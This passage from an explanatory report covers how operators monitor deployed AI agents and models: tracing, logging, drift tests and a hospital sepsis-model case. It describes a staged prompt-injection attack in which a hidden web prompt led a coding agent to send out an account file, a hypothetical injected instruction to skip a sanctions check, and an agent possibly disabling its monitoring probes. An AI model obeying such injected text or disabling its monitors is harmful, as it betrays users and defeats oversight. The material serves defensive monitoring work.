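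Blocking chatbot websites on the office network would not stop an employee from using them on her own phone. Giving staff a good approved tool might reduce the temptation, though the people discussed in the workshop remarks already had one. Rao and colleagues do not estimate how common the practice is.

### What operators could see but do not collect

Some of the information operators lack is in their own systems. The bank can't see its provider's verdicts or other customers' traffic, and it may not receive the full reasoning. But it can keep the sanctions record from step 14, the version name returned with each reply, the date of every change to its own instructions, and the complaints that follow. If it discards the sanctions record, it may never learn why the agent refused the applicant, however much the provider discloses.

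The best evidence on what operators can see of a supplied system comes from practitioners whose own companies appear to have built the models they monitored. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, who monitored predictive models such as those for detecting fraud. In sessions of about an hour, they described real incidents and the information they had used to investigate them.

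| Information | Sessions in which teams systematically collected it (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Summary statistics on the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs as they reached the model | 5 |
| Statistics on the actions taken as a result | 4 |
| Measured outcomes, such as sales or customer feedback | 4 |
| A map of how data flows through the system | 2 |

Teams without a map of their data had to trace faults by hand. One spent "a pretty busy two weeks" linking a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the incoming data. Even a team with a map took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. One practitioner said their team recorded every configuration version, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with sudden shifts in the results. Other teams relied on people elsewhere in the company to notice odd outputs and complain.

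Some teams lacked this information for reasons other than neglect. One wanted customer feedback but had nowhere in the product to ask for it. Others couldn't measure a model's effect by leaving some cases untreated, because of regulation or the risk of losses. Extensive monitoring also produced many false alarms, which one team reduced by treating a shift as important only when several signals moved together.

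The study relies on what practitioners said, and the researchers did not examine dashboards or incident records. It gives the number of organisations as six in one place and seven in another. The researchers recruited partly through online communities for people who operate machine learning systems, so the participants may have been more interested in monitoring than most. Even so, the gaps in their monitoring suggest that operators with full access to a model can still miss a lot.

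### How many organisations monitor at all

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* is the source of the widely repeated figure that 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems in production for accuracy, drift and misuse. It surveyed 351 people online between February and May 2025. Pacific AI, which paid for the survey, describes itself as a healthcare AI governance company in its press release, *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), so it has a commercial interest in organisations worrying about their governance. Gradient Flow publishes a statement of editorial independence, but it recruited respondents partly through its own newsletter and Pacific AI's, so the sample is unlikely to be representative.

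The figure is also hard to interpret because only 30% of organisations in the survey had put generative AI into production. Many of those that reported no monitoring may have had nothing to monitor. And since 48% reported monitoring, some of them must have been thinking of other kinds of AI, or of systems still on trial. The survey therefore doesn't show what share of organisations with a live generative system monitor it.

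The result for small companies is even less reliable. Gradient Flow gives the share that monitor as 9% in its key findings and 29% in its closing discussion. About 112 respondents came from companies with 500 or fewer employees, so the two figures represent roughly 10 and 32 people. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the 9% without mentioning the 29% or the sponsor.

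Other surveys use different definitions. TechTarget's *AI governance gaps slow deployment despite rising investments* (2025) summarises a survey of more than 300 AI practitioners in which 30% lacked formal monitoring for drift. The summary omits the survey's sponsor and sampling method, so the figure is weak evidence. Leest and colleagues cite another survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones. Because that figure combines the two groups, it can't show how many respondents neglected monitoring.

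Gradient Flow's respondents also named obstacles to AI governance in general, which includes monitoring. The most common, cited by 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders, was pressure to get products to market quickly. About a third cited a lack of budget, and a similar share cited a lack of knowledge inside the organisation. More disclosure by providers might make monitoring cheaper, but operators would still need time, money and staff to do it.

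## Recording what the system does

An operator can investigate only what its software recorded while the agent was running, so recording only final answers isn't enough. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a final answer can hide a loop, a tool call with invalid arguments, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. They reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found none that covered a whole production system, from the incoming data to what the business does with the output.

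Operators can record an agent's steps inside the application, at a gateway between the application and the model, or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent.

| Place | Captured | Missed | Needed from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Model calls, tool calls, and the bank's own case numbers | Anything the developers did not add recording code for | The model's version, token counts and any reasoning, sent with each reply |
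| Gateway | All prompts and replies that pass through it, from every application | The tools themselves, the final decision, and traffic that avoids the gateway | An interface that accepts requests from an intermediary |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections, and messages to and from the model | Work on other companies' computers, and the business reason for a task | Nothing beyond its ordinary replies |

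### Inside the application

Developers can add code that records each call an application makes to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common formats for these records so that different companies' tools can read them. Each record, or "span", covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets the field names for model calls and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for whole agent runs.

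These conventions are not yet stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. Version 1.37 renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, warns that a dashboard that filters on an old name can lose part of its data without showing an error. If the bank counted its model calls that way, it might mistake the missing data for a drop in use.

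Ready-made recording code covers many common frameworks, but it may miss tools that a company wrote itself, which could easily include the bank's sanctions lookup. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording code for such tools by hand.

The application also can't record what happens on the provider's computers, but providers have started to share records of it. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format, including those from agents it runs for its customers.

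### At a gateway

A gateway receives requests from all the bank's applications, forwards them to a model and returns the replies. This gives the bank a single log covering every team, even those that never added recording code.

The gateway records tool results only as they appear in the application's prompts. If the bank's application drops the date of birth from the sanctions lookup result before putting it into the next prompt, the gateway's log will show that the model had no date to compare, but not that the sanctions service supplied one. The bank would need a record from inside the application to find the fault.

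Intermediaries can also make it harder to tell which model replied. OpenTelemetry cautions that a record may name the wrong provider, because some services forward requests to other companies' models. The model names in the request and reply, and the server's address, may help to identify the actual provider.

A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so the bank has to block other routes from its network. Existing logs can also reveal some systems that compliance staff don't know about. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that scans trace data and automatically registers any undocumented AI system. This would work only for systems that already send traces somewhere the software can read them.

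### In the operating system

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, argue that application-level records are easy to bypass, because an agent can use a single shell command to start programs that the application never logs. Ordinary system monitoring would catch those programs but wouldn't link them to the agent's task. Their tool, AgentSight, records both sides. It uses eBPF, a way of running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system, and works as follows:

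1. A probe attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses. It copies messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Other probes record the programs that the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. A filter keeps events from the agent and any programs descended from it, and discards the rest of the machine's activity.
3. AgentSight links each model reply to events in the next 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both.
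4. A second language model reads the linked trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

To stage an attack, the researchers asked a software development agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file containing account information to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers don't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

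With AgentSight running, the coding agent Claude Code took 3.4% longer to understand a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile. Each task was run three times with AgentSight and three times without. The average slowdown is 2.9%, which the paper's abstract gives as "less than 3%". The code-writing task took only about 23 seconds, so chance could account for some of the extra second. These running times also don't include the price of the second model.

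The bank could use a tool like this only on machines it controls, so it could not monitor an agent inside a vendor's product. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to switch off the probes, although Zheng and colleagues call the points they monitor "tamper-proof".

### The trace of one application

The table below shows part of the bank's trace for the applicant whom the agent confused with someone on the sanctions list. The field names come from OpenTelemetry's conventions, and the values are invented.

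| Operation | Field | Value | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | `gen_ai.operation.name` | invoke_agent | Yes |
| | `gen_ai.agent.id` | agent-07 | If there is one |
| | `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version` | Account opening, 4.2 | If available |
| | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Application 88-1407 | If available |
| | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The bank's rules for checking applicants | No |
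| Step 13: model call | `gen_ai.provider.name` | The model company | Yes |
| | `gen_ai.request.model` | model-x | If available |
| | `gen_ai.response.model` | model-x-2026-08 | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 6,200 | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.input.messages` | The application and the results so far | No |
| | `gen_ai.output.messages` | A request to run the sanctions lookup | No |
| Step 14: tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name` | sanctions_lookup | Recommended |
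| | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_14 | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Applicant's name, born 03/04/1988 | No |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | One match, born 4 March 1988 | No |
| | `error.type` | Empty, because the lookup ran normally | Only after an error |
| Step 25: model call | `gen_ai.output.messages` | "Refuse: sanctions match" | No |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the bank would know that the lookup ran without an error. It would not have recorded either date of birth, so it couldn't discover that the applicant was born on 3 April and the listed person on 4 March. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it can be expensive to store, privacy rules may apply, and the people who maintain a system may not be entitled to read customers' data. An operator that wants to investigate wrong decisions has to turn on recording of this content.

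The bank also has to add fields for the clerk's decision, the letter of refusal and any complaint, because the trace ends with the agent's recommendation.

### Whether anyone authorised the action

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For such actions, an operator needs to know both what the agent did and whether it had permission.

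Suppose that at step 18 the agent fetches the applicant's credit history. The trace contains the request and the result. The credit agency accepted the bank's login, but that doesn't establish that the agent had the authority to fetch the history. That authority depends on whether the applicant agreed to a credit check, whether the bank's policy called for one, and whether the clerk's instructions covered it. OpenTelemetry's fields for agent runs and tool calls don't include one for the name of whoever approved an action.

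The same problem affects the earlier rule that an agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. A monitor can test that rule only if the bank also records the approval. The bank could give each approval a number, store the approver's name, the permitted action and an expiry date under it, and require the agent to include the number in its tool call. Even then, the bank would know only that someone used the manager's login, not whether the manager had read the request.

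An agent may also take instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An applicant could hide text in an uploaded document telling the agent to skip the sanctions check, and that text would reach the model in the same input field as the genuine documents. In AgentSight's staged attack, the second model detected that sending a system file to a stranger didn't fit the task of building a program. An unauthorised credit check would look like a normal part of opening an account, so the same method might well miss it.

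### Agent identifiers and tamper-evident logs

If several agents share one login, the bank may not be able to tell which of them fetched the credit history. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would let the other parties to an interaction know whether an agent is involved and which one. The `gen_ai.agent.id` field partly serves this purpose inside the bank, but the bank would have to send the identifier with its request for the credit agency to see it. Few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented had a stable identifier of this kind.

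An identifier that is just text is easy to copy, so the bank can sign each request with a secret cryptographic key. The credit agency can then confirm that the request came from a holder of the key. But the signature doesn't show whether the bank allowed that agent to make that request.

The bank may also need to prove later that nobody altered its log. It can do this by chaining hashes, the short codes that change if anyone alters the data. If $r_n$ is the $n$th record and $H$ is the hash function, the bank computes

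$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If an employee later changes the date of birth in record 14, then $h_{14}$ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

An employee who can edit the log may also be able to recompute all the later hashes. To guard against this, the bank can send the last hash of each day to an outside auditor. With a common hash function such as SHA-256, the hash is only 32 bytes long, and the auditor can't read customer data from it. If someone then rewrote the log, its final hash would no longer match the auditor's copy.

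Chaining protects records only after the bank has made them. It can't reveal a step that the application never recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. An employee could also alter the day's records before the hash goes to the auditor, so a bank worried about this could send a hash every hour.

### Is it impractical to log everything?

Srikumar and Nguyen also use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. They claim that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, the cost of "retaining and processing" the data becomes impractical. They give no figures for storage, and storage would be cheap for this bank.

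If each step produces 20 KB of data, the bank's 50,000 daily steps produce 1 GB a day, or 183 GB in six months. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping all of it would cost less than $5 a month.

The bank could easily store much more than that by accident. The field for a model's input contains the whole chat history, so recording it at every step saves the same text again and again. If every step is a model call that adds 20 KB to the history, one application takes up

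$$20 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 25) = 6{,}500 \text{ KB}$$

instead of 500 KB. The bank would then store 13 GB a day and about 2.4 TB in six months, which would still cost only about $60 a month at the same price. Services that make logs searchable charge more. At an assumed $3 for each gigabyte they receive, 13 GB would cost $39 a day. A company with a thousand times as many applications would pay $39,000 a day, and might reasonably call that impractical. It could avoid most of the cost by storing each message once.

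Analysis is more expensive. At ten minutes per trace, reading all 2,000 would take staff 333 hours a day, the full working time of about 42 people. Anthropic's figures for Clio suggest that software can summarise text cheaply, but people still have to review whatever it flags.

Writing and maintaining the recording code for each new framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). Engineers have to find where to attach the code, match the framework's operations to OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, test the result and keep it up to date. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work.

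Srikumar and Nguyen's stronger objection is that even a bank willing to pay can't collect everything, because the data is spread among companies that don't share it. The bank can record its query to the sanctions service and the response, but only the service can explain why it returned a match. The model provider and the company that checks identity documents also have their own records. Each company may use different case numbers and delete its logs on a different date. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format, which would make such records easier to combine. But to obtain them, the bank would also need contracts that oblige its suppliers to keep the relevant logs and hand them over.

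Their advice to monitor high-risk agents more closely than, say, one that summarises meetings makes sense for analysing records. It is less persuasive as a reason for the bank to discard its onboarding agent's records, since storing them costs little and the bank can't tell in advance which applicant will complain.

### Personal data and the surveillance of staff

Privacy is a good reason to discard logged inputs. If a bank uses an AI system to handle applications, a complete log is a second copy of the applicants' passport details, addresses and credit histories, in a system that engineers can search. A thief could steal this data from the log without breaking into the bank's customer database. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on a European Commission code site, advises organisations to tell users when they log or reuse their data, and to control access to stored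 inputs.

The log may also record what the clerk typed and how long she looked at each recommendation. If she routinely approves refusals within four seconds, the bank learns that its human check isn't working. But her manager could use the same timings to rank staff by speed, which would encourage her to check even less. Staff who think managers read their prompts may also take their questions to a private chatbot.

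Protecting privacy can make monitoring less effective. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 machine learning practitioners in Europe and identified seven trade-offs in moving models into production. One was that privacy limits on monitoring made it harder to ensure that a running system was correct. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks and social media.

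If the bank redacts dates of birth, it removes the evidence it needs to explain the wrongful refusal. It could instead replace each date with a code, using the same code whenever the same date appears. An investigator could then see that the two dates differed, but not that 03/04 could mean either 3 April or 4 March. Redaction works better for details that rarely explain an error, such as phone numbers.

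Sampling means keeping only some of the traces. Srikumar and Nguyen mention network engineers who log one in every 1,000 data packets. At that rate, the bank would keep two applications a day and capture a serious error about once every 250 days. A better method is to wait until each application is finished, then keep every refusal and a random 5% of acceptances. If the bank refuses 100 people a day, it would keep 195 traces out of 2,000. Those would include the trace for everyone who complained about a refusal, but the bank would lose 95% of the traces in which the agent accepted a forged passport.

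Short retention also makes forged passports harder to investigate, because the bank may discover the fraud only months later. The law can also limit how short retention can be, since the EU AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. The bank can delete records without breaking the hash chain if it chains a hash of each record instead of the record itself. It should add a random number to each record before hashing it and delete that number along with the record. Otherwise, someone could recover a date of birth by hashing every possible date and looking for a match.

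Restricting access preserves the most evidence. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and replies separately from the rest of the trace, with their own access controls. Engineers could then see timings and errors without seeing customers' data, and an investigator could open one applicant's file after a complaint. The bank could also keep the clerk's timings in the restricted store and log each time someone opens it. Bandara and colleagues suggest that compliance software should read only a system's settings, not its prompts or personal data. Such software could confirm that redaction was switched on, for example, but someone at the bank would need access to the trace to find out why the agent refused an applicant.

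## Measuring whether the system still performs

A trace can show that the bank's agent consulted the sanctions list and recommended refusal, but not whether refusal was right. The operator is often the only party that can find out, because complaints and fraud losses reach the bank, not its provider. Similarly, a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will become seriously ill learns which ones did, while the company that sold the model and any regulator that wants performance figures usually have to ask the hospital.

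To measure performance, the operator labels a sample of past cases with the correct answers and counts how often the system was wrong. Without these labels, the operator can detect only some of the changes that matter.

### Two kinds of drift

Let $X$ be an application and $Y$ the correct decision on it. One kind of drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, as when an advertising campaign brings in students with short credit histories. The other is a change in the relation between inputs and correct decisions, $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, forgers might buy a better printer, so that a passport image that once almost always came from an honest applicant now comes from a forger one time in fifty. The applications look the same as before, but the correct decision on some of them has changed.

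The bank can detect the first kind without labels. If students normally send 200 of the 2,000 daily applications, a day with 400 is clearly unusual. The second kind can't be detected without labels. The agent bases its recommendation on the application alone, so if the mix of applications and the agent both stay the same, any statistic computed from applications and recommendations keeps the same distribution. No test on those statistics can reveal that the forgeries have improved.

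A change in the inputs may be harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, including digits that were blurred, moved sideways or up and down, or covered with a zigzag. Moving the digits looked the least damaging to the human eye, but it was the only distortion tested that consistently reduced the network's accuracy. An alarm for any change in the inputs could have gone off for all of these distortions.

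Operators without labels can monitor a proxy for performance. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, propose monitoring signals such as a network's uncertainty about its inputs. They ran no new experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody fully understands where these methods work. Uncertainty would do little to catch the better forgeries, since the agent could be as confident about them as about genuine passports.

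Simpler proxies can still catch large faults. One team interviewed by Leest and colleagues expected its model to predict positive in about 5% of cases, and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with either the population or the model. Another team split its predictions by subgroup after a shift and found that every subgroup had changed, though in different ways. This suggested an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied the model's data.

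### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose the bank's staff recheck 100 randomly chosen applications a day and find that the agent normally makes errors in 3% of them, including minor ones such as a misread address. The bank wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 5%. One day's count isn't enough to tell, because even at the 3% rate, about 18% of days would have five or more applications with errors.

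The cumulative-sum test combines evidence across days. After each labelled case, the bank adds a number to a running total and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

The number $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be at an error rate of 5% with how probable it would be at 3%:

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \ln(0.05/0.03) = +0.511 & \text{if the agent was wrong} \\ \ln(0.95/0.97) = -0.021 & \text{if it was right} \end{cases}$$

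An error raises the total from zero to 0.511, and about 25 correct cases bring it back to zero. At a 3% error rate, errors come once in 33 cases on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 5%, they come once in 20 cases on average, before the total has returned to zero, so it climbs. The bank raises an alarm when the total reaches 5, which takes at least ten errors.

At the higher rate, the average change per case is

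$$0.05 \times 0.5108 - 0.95 \times 0.02083 \approx 0.00575$$

so the total should take about $5 / 0.00575 \approx 870$ cases to reach 5, or about nine days. This simple estimate ignores the resets, which shorten the wait. Allowing for them gives an average of about seven days.

The resets matter more the longer the system has performed well. Without them, the total would fall by about 0.49 a day at the old error rate and reach –49 after 100 days. If errors then rose to 5%, the total would take nearly three months just to return to zero.

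Podkopaev and Ramdas name two quantities for judging such methods, the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. The bank can improve one only by worsening the other. The figures below are approximate and allow for the resets.

| Alarm level | Average delay if errors rise to 5% | Average time to a false alarm if errors stay at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 days | 40 days |
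| 5 | 7 days | 1 year |
| 7 | 11 days | 7 years |

The test takes longer to detect changes smaller than the one the bank designed it for. If errors rose only to 3.9%, the total would barely tend to climb, and an alarm would take about 25 days on average. Rare errors take even longer to detect. To detect a doubling of serious errors from 0.2% to 0.4%, the bank would have to recalculate the two numbers for those rates. With 100 labels a day, it would then wait about two months for an alarm, and by then the agent would have made more than 400 serious errors.

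An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The applicants may have changed, or the provider may have updated the model.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A bank might instead run an ordinary significance test every morning. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, but only if the bank fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If it runs a separate test on each day's cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. If it pools all the cases so far, the chance grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. It still grows as long as the bank keeps testing, because random variation could produce a significant result in any new test.

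Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated yes-or-no results whose true average never changed. They calculated an ordinary lower limit for the average, designed to be too high at most 10% of the time. The limit met that standard when they checked each sequence once. When they checked repeatedly as the data came in, more than 10% of the sequences soon had at least one false alarm.

The bank could divide its allowance for false alarms among all its future tests. Under one scheme, the first test gets 61% of the allowance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Later tests then raise an alarm only when the evidence is very strong. In the simulations, this correction gave less precise limits than a *confidence sequence*, the method Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend.

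A confidence sequence gives a new lower limit $L_t$ for the true error rate $R$ after every case, with a guarantee that covers all of them together:

$$P(\text{there is any } t \text{ at which } L_t > R) \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at most a 5% chance that any limit is ever too high, even if the bank checks every one for years. One way to calculate the limits is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is higher than some value, such as 3%. If the rate is 3%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. If it does grow that much, the bank can rule out 3%. Repeating this for other values gives the lower limit.

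Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into an alarm as follows:

1. Before launch, the operator tests the system on labelled cases and calculates an upper limit for its original error rate.
2. It chooses a tolerance, which is the largest rise it is willing to ignore.
3. After each new labelled case, or each batch, it updates the lower limit for the current error rate.
4. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerance.

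The operator divides $\delta$ between the two limits, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below $\delta$. The operator doesn't need to know how the inputs have changed, and a version of the method works even if the error rate keeps drifting.

This protection makes the method slower. If the bank found 30 errors in 1,000 cases before launch, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 4.3%. Even with no tolerance, the lower limit would have to pass 4.3% before the alarm went off. If errors rose to 5%, this would take well over a month at 100 labels a day. The cumulative-sum test is faster partly because it treats the original 3% as exact. If the true rate had been 4% all along, that test would probably raise an alarm within weeks, even though the agent hadn't deteriorated.

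A confidence sequence that starts at launch also responds slowly to late changes, because a year of good results outweighs a bad fortnight. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ cases. At $\delta = 0.05$ that is only 20 cases, so the bank would need a far smaller $\delta$ to guarantee an average of a year between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for late changes, which detects larger rises in errors sooner on average.

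### Late, costly and biased labels

Both methods depend on labels, and the most reliable labels often come late. If the bank learns about a forged passport three months after opening the account, even an ideal test can't detect the mistake sooner. Two of the seven groups that Leest and colleagues interviewed said delayed feedback kept them from validating their models in a reasonable time. Staff who recheck applications can supply labels the next day, but a good forgery may fool both them and the agent. The bank could use the staff's labels to raise alarms quickly, then use later fraud losses to find out how often the staff were wrong.

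Rechecking is also expensive. At ten minutes each, rechecking 100 applications a day takes 17 hours, or the full working time of about two people. If the bank rechecked only 20 a day to save money, the nine-day estimate would rise to about six weeks.

Labels can also misrepresent performance if they come from unrepresentative cases. If only one in ten wrongly refused applicants complains, a bank that counts complaints would find only a tenth of its wrongful refusals, and could seem to improve by making its complaints form harder to find. Rechecking a random sample avoids this problem, but the agent refuses only 100 of the 2,000 applicants each day, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about five refusals. The bank could instead recheck a random 50 refusals and 50 acceptances, and run a separate cumulative-sum test on each group.

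The system's own decisions can also prevent the bank from learning the outcome. If the agent refuses someone as a likely fraudster, the bank never finds out whether that person would have misused an account. Two of the teams in Leest and colleagues' study dealt with this by taking no action on a small control group. One of them still made predictions for part of its traffic but didn't act on them, so it could compare the predictions with what happened. Regulation or the risk of losses ruled this out for the teams mentioned earlier, and the bank likewise can't open accounts for apparent matches on a sanctions list as an experiment. Experienced staff could review a random sample of refusals without seeing the agent's recommendation, although the bank would then have their judgement rather than an observed outcome.

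People may also disagree about what a correct answer is. Leest and colleagues found that data scientists tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the true frequency in the population, while business staff wanted it to trigger a particular number of actions. A team has to agree on what counts as correct before it can calculate an error rate.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-documented example of operators measuring a supplier's model comes from US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their 2021 study and several later ones found that it performed poorly.

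These studies commonly measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the model's first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital couldn't tell from another hospital's result whether the model would work on its own patients.

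Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

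| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first at every site. On the same visits, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. So the 2021 findings don't describe the current model, but they matter to many hospitals. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

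The new results also support measuring performance locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. When those patients are included, the model flagged only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan in advance (last row of the table).

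The result also depends on what evaluators count. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about one in 69 high scores came within the four hours before sepsis began. The first figure is more useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, and the second for estimating how often an alert will interrupt a nurse unnecessarily.

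The model's alerts may also have affected the labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture and the patient's organs were failing. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, making it more likely to count as correct. An alert might also lead to early treatment that prevented organ failure, and so count as a false alarm. The researchers found that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect on the labels was limited. But the comparison may still favour the second version somewhat, because it triggered the alerts while the first ran silently. Running both silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

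The definition of sepsis is open to dispute, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluates Epic's model against several definitions. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives. Their data came from the first 2 to 18 months after each site adopted the new version, so the researchers can't rule out later drift.

### How many hospitals check

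Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. The University of Minnesota reported a sample of 2,425. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. This is awkward because a hospital that buys a model knows less about how it was made and has more reason to check it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' possible explanations, including cost, a lack of technical skill and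 a belief that nobody requires testing.

The following year's survey also covered monitoring after launch. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports what share of hospitals using predictive models ran each kind of check on most or all of their models.

| Check | Share of hospitals using predictive models, 2024 |
|---|---|
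| Accuracy on local data | 66% |
| Bias on local data | 53% |
| Monitoring after launch | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results, which may include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and about half of those surveyed didn't respond, although Everson and colleagues weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally. "Monitoring" could mean anything from a daily statistical test to a yearly meeting. The survey is still much stronger evidence than the online company surveys described earlier, and it suggests that nearly half of hospitals with predictive models did not consistently monitor them.

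Hospitals that monitored consistently were about as likely to have adopted generative AI by 2024 (40%) as those that didn't (39%). *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most commonly to write notes from recordings of medical appointments. The accuracy of these notes is harder to measure than that of a sepsis prediction, because the prediction can be checked against whether the patient developed sepsis, while later events may never reveal that a note omitted an allergy. Someone has to compare the note with the recording, which is possible only if the hospital has kept it.

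It is also unclear how well most monitoring methods work in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it on a live system. Another 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. An operator that buys a monitoring tool may therefore have to test the tool too, for example by adding known errors to a copy of its records and measuring how long the tool takes to raise an alarm.

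## Detecting unannounced changes to the model

When the bank's error rate rises, its staff can compare this month's files with last month's to see whether the applicants have changed. A change in the model is harder to find, because the model's name in the bank's log can stay the same while its behaviour changes.

### How a model changes under the same name

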